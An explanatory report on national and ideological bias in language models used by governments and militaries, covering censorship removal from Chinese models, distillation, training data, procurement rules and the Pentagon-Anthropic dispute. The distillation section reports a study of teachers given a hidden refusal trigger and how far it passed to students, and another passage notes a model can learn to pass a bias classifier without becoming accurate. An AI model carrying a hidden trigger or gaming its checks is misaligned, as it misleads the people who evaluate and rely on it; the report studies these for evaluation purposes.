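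Outside tests in early 2025 were less favourable. China Media Project (2025) found that R1 1776 handled most contentious subjects with more nuance in English, but that its Chinese answers had changed little. They still described Taiwan as part of China "since ancient times" and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. The training data covered several languages, so including a language does not guarantee that the correction will work in that language.

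The American company Lazarus AI more recently reported a much larger effect from retraining Alibaba's Qwen3.5 in two steps. It first trained the model on direct answers to questions that the original had refused to answer or had answered with a slant. It then had the model write more answers, scored them with a small classifier that detects Chinese state framing, and rewarded the ones that scored well. *ReAligned-Qwen3.5-2B* reports that the share of biased answers fell from 84.2% to 4.1% on the company's own benchmark.

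That figure calls for caution because a model can learn to pass a classifier without becoming accurate. The benchmark concerns Chinese censorship, so a model could also score close to zero and still favour the United States. Lazarus AI acknowledges that the model may overcorrect towards Western institutions' framing and that its behaviour may vary between languages. It also notes that the same method could push a model in another ideological direction.

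Researchers can also edit the model's weights directly. They find the direction in which its internal activity differs between sensitive and neutral prompts, then edit the weights to remove it. For example, if the internal activity is (3, 4) and the unwanted direction is the first coordinate, removing it leaves (0, 4). But refusals on political subjects and refusals of dangerous requests partly share a direction, so a crude edit weakens both.

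A team at Imperial College London tried to avoid this with Snowdon 1.1, a modified version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The team looked for the edit that would change the model's other predictions least, among those that would remove the unwanted behaviour equally well. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. FriendliAI's *What the Re-alignment Targets* reports that Snowdon refuses 97.8% of unsafe requests, compared with 98.5% for the original model and 73.2% after a cruder edit of the same strength. These figures show that an edit can preserve safety behaviour, but they don't measure how evenly the model treats countries.

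Removing refusals does not necessarily remove the official viewpoint. Colville and colleagues note that "uncensored" copies of DeepSeek still selected and framed information as the original did. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reviews several attempts to retrain or edit DeepSeek-R1 and concludes that its censorship can be changed, but cannot simply be removed to leave a neutral model. The attempts described here support that conclusion, since most of them changed the model considerably but left some of the censorship in place.

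### Learning from a Chinese model

Some companies use distillation to get a Chinese model's skills without its politics. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the output of a "teacher". The American company CTGT trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS this way, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher for financial tasks. It then asked 152 pairs of questions, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, which both involved famine under a communist government.

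*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, posted by CTGT's founder as cgorlla, reports that the teacher's treatment of the two kinds of subject differed by 45 points on a 100-point scale. Every student stayed within one point of its original American model. A commenter objected that the training data covered only finance, so there was little censorship to pass on. CTGT had chosen that data deliberately, to test whether a trait could pass through unrelated material. Earlier research had shown that it can when teacher and student start from the same weights, but these models did not.

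The student model was American from the start, so the result is little evidence that censorship can be removed from a Chinese model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) nevertheless presents it that way. CTGT plans to repeat the test with a student built on Qwen, where a transfer is more likely.

The method of distillation also affects how much of a teacher's behaviour a student model picks up. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) tested teachers that had been given a hidden trigger that made them refuse. Students that learned only from the teacher's written output picked up little of this behaviour, while those that learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible token picked up considerably more. A buyer would need to know which method a contractor used as well as which model was the teacher.

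### Changing the training text

The most fundamental remedy is to change the pre-training data. A developer can remove state-coordinated text or dilute it by adding more independent text. The experiment described earlier suggests this could work, since adding Chinese state news made a model's answers more favourable to the government. But the experiment only tested adding text, and removing it from a full-sized model's data may not have an equal and opposite effect.

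Blocking known government and news sites would miss most of the material, because only 12% of the matches in the Chinese training text came from those sites. If the same 12% applied to the political documents with the highest share of matches, blocking the sites would lower that share from 24% to just under 22%. Searching for the copied wording would catch far more, but it requires a collection of the original articles, which researchers have for China but not for many other states.

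To halve a 24% share by dilution, a developer would have to add enough independent documents to double the total. This may be possible in Chinese or Russian, but enough independent documents may not exist in a language where the government publishes much of the political text.

Removing official text could also make a model less useful. An analyst who wants to anticipate Beijing's response needs a model that can explain Beijing's arguments in detail. Clean training text also would not prevent post-training from introducing a new preference. Bladon and Bent think much research on bias overlooks this possibility because it assumes that a remedy must operate on the data.

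### What the ministry wants the model to do

Every method of reducing bias needs a standard to aim for, and no standard is neutral. Lazarus AI aims for what it calls international institutional consensus, based on sources such as historical evidence, human rights documentation and academic work. The Imperial team wrote a constitution grounded in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Chinese government would dispute both standards, but outsiders can at least read the constitution and challenge specific clauses.

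A defence ministry may be tempted to tune a model to its own country's aims, but this can unintentionally hide bad news in assessments. Suppose country X asks whether its ally Z would let X's aircraft use Z's bases in a war. Before tuning, the model answers "Z would refuse" 70% of the time (log-odds of +0.85). The ministry then has its officers rank answers, and 60% of them prefer the answer that assumes Z's support, perhaps because the official war plan also assumes it.

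Under the idealised formula for post-training given earlier, with the same penalty of 0.2, these rankings shift the log-odds of a refusal by 2.03 towards "Z would agree", to −1.18. The model now predicts a refusal only about 24% of the time, so most planners who asked once would read that the bases were available. A country-swap test might expose the problem. If the model still predicted that a rival's ally would refuse in the same circumstances, the tuning would have distorted its predictions about X's own ally.

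One way to avoid this is to keep the assessment model even-handed and state the national aims only in the prompts used for planning. Another is to use several models and show where they disagree. In the example, a second model that X had not tuned would probably still have included the possibility of refusal. Using several models means more reading, and a commander under pressure may choose the most welcome answer. The Cipher Brief's *Your AI Isn't My AI* warns of a related problem: two colleagues who consult different models may receive different answers, and neither will know what was left out unless someone compares them.

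### Nationally built models

Many governments want models of their own, and companies or public bodies are building them in India, France, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In *Sovereign Large Language Models*, Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues (2025) argue for national models from a Ukrainian point of view. A national model reduces dependence on foreign suppliers and can keep sensitive data inside the country. It may also perform better in the local language. The Bulgarian model BgGPT, for instance, sometimes beat ChatGPT and Llama on Bulgarian school exams.

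For armed forces, control may be the strongest argument for building a national model. A ministry that holds the weights can inspect the model, freeze a version and run it on a closed network, and no foreign company can withdraw it. However, any model that can be downloaded offers much the same control, and building a national one is expensive. Brazil has set aside $200 million for its own.

Some developers of "national" models start from a foreign model and add local text, so the label can also mislead. Ito and Takaguchi found that certain Japanese models built on Qwen or DeepSeek were registered as "domestic base models" in government-backed projects. A ministry that bought one to avoid foreign influence could still be exposed to it.

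There is little evidence that national models are less biased in how they treat different countries. The Bulgarian exam results measure knowledge and language skill rather than bias. Researchers who examined political answers found different biases. The Emirati model, for example, repeated its government's denials. GigaChat favored American accounts of history, which suggests that a model built in a country may not even reflect that country's viewpoint.

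The risk that a national model replaces foreign bias with domestic bias is probably greatest where the press is least free, because training data mainly in the national language would include more of the government's own text. A fair test would compare the national model with foreign ones on disputes that involve the builder's country and on disputes that do not. If the national model was more even-handed than the foreign ones only on disputes that do not involve the builder's country, the builder would have replaced one bias with the other.

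### What American rules require

The main American rule is Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, models should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, models should be nonpartisan, and developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into their answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order's leading example of such an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion.

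An agency could read the first principle as covering a model that calls an act genocide when one country commits it and a lesser crime when another does, but the order does not require the agency to check for this. The word "intentionally" also excludes preferences that raters create by accident, which may be a common source of bias between countries.

Under procurement guidance that the White House budget office issued in December 2025, agencies ask vendors for documents such as model descriptions and acceptable-use policies, and for a way to report bad answers. Vendors can therefore comply with much of the guidance through disclosure. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, which include many of the networks where a bias between countries would matter most.

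The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 required officials to set benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days and to make them a main criterion in buying models. Its stated concern was ideological tuning, so a test of slant in American politics could satisfy the requirement without checking whether a model's answers change when one country is swapped for another. At the same time, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports from the court's opinion.

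Limits on Chinese models are mostly based on the models' origin. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to exclude AI from DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer. A wider policy was still unsettled in July 2026, when Albergotti described an active debate inside the administration over Chinese models that anyone can download. Bans based on origin are simple to state, but they involve no test for bias, so they cannot show whether an approved American model is more even-handed.

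### Europe, NATO and China

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It will require developers of civilian systems that it classes as high-risk to examine their data for biases that could harm people's safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. This requirement has not yet taken effect, and it protects people rather than states. Colville and colleagues identify another gap, which is that Europeans could receive Chinese government narratives from a chatbot without knowing that its developer had built it on a Chinese model.

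NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI commit allies to reduce unintended bias in systems and data, but they set no test or threshold. Australia and the Czech Republic barred DeepSeek's products from government use in 2025 because of security concerns. The bans address those concerns more directly than they address bias.

The official text that comes closest to testing how models treat countries is a Chinese collection of 2,100 sample questions. Ito and Takaguchi report that a state standards institute and Fudan University published it in 2024 to help developers meet China's safety requirements. Sixty of the questions concern discrimination against specific countries, and 700 concern "socialist core values". The 60 appear to test for hostile content about a country, so a model could pass them while still judging two countries by different standards.

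In *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds call on governments to audit models routinely and correct biases before deployment. A country-swap test would be a modest addition to a contract. Suppose a model favours one country in 60% of the pairs in which it favours either. A buyer would need about 190 such pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The full test would need more pairs, because in many of them the model would favour neither country.

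### When the vendor is the risk

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised a separate concern about who can change a model after the government has bought it. Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on military use, and in March 2026 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. The department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

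On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

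Critics consider the ruling too broad. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

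A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in August on a parallel designation under another law, ruling that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two decisions concern different statutes, so both can stand for now. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request still appeared undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it.

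The government's argument is relevant to bias, although the case was not about whether Claude treats countries evenly. Any company that updates a model can change how the model treats countries, deliberately or as a side effect of another improvement. That includes the vendors that accepted the Pentagon's terms, so excluding one company does not reduce the risk from the others. A contract could reduce that risk by fixing the version in use and requiring a repeat of the country-swap test before each update.
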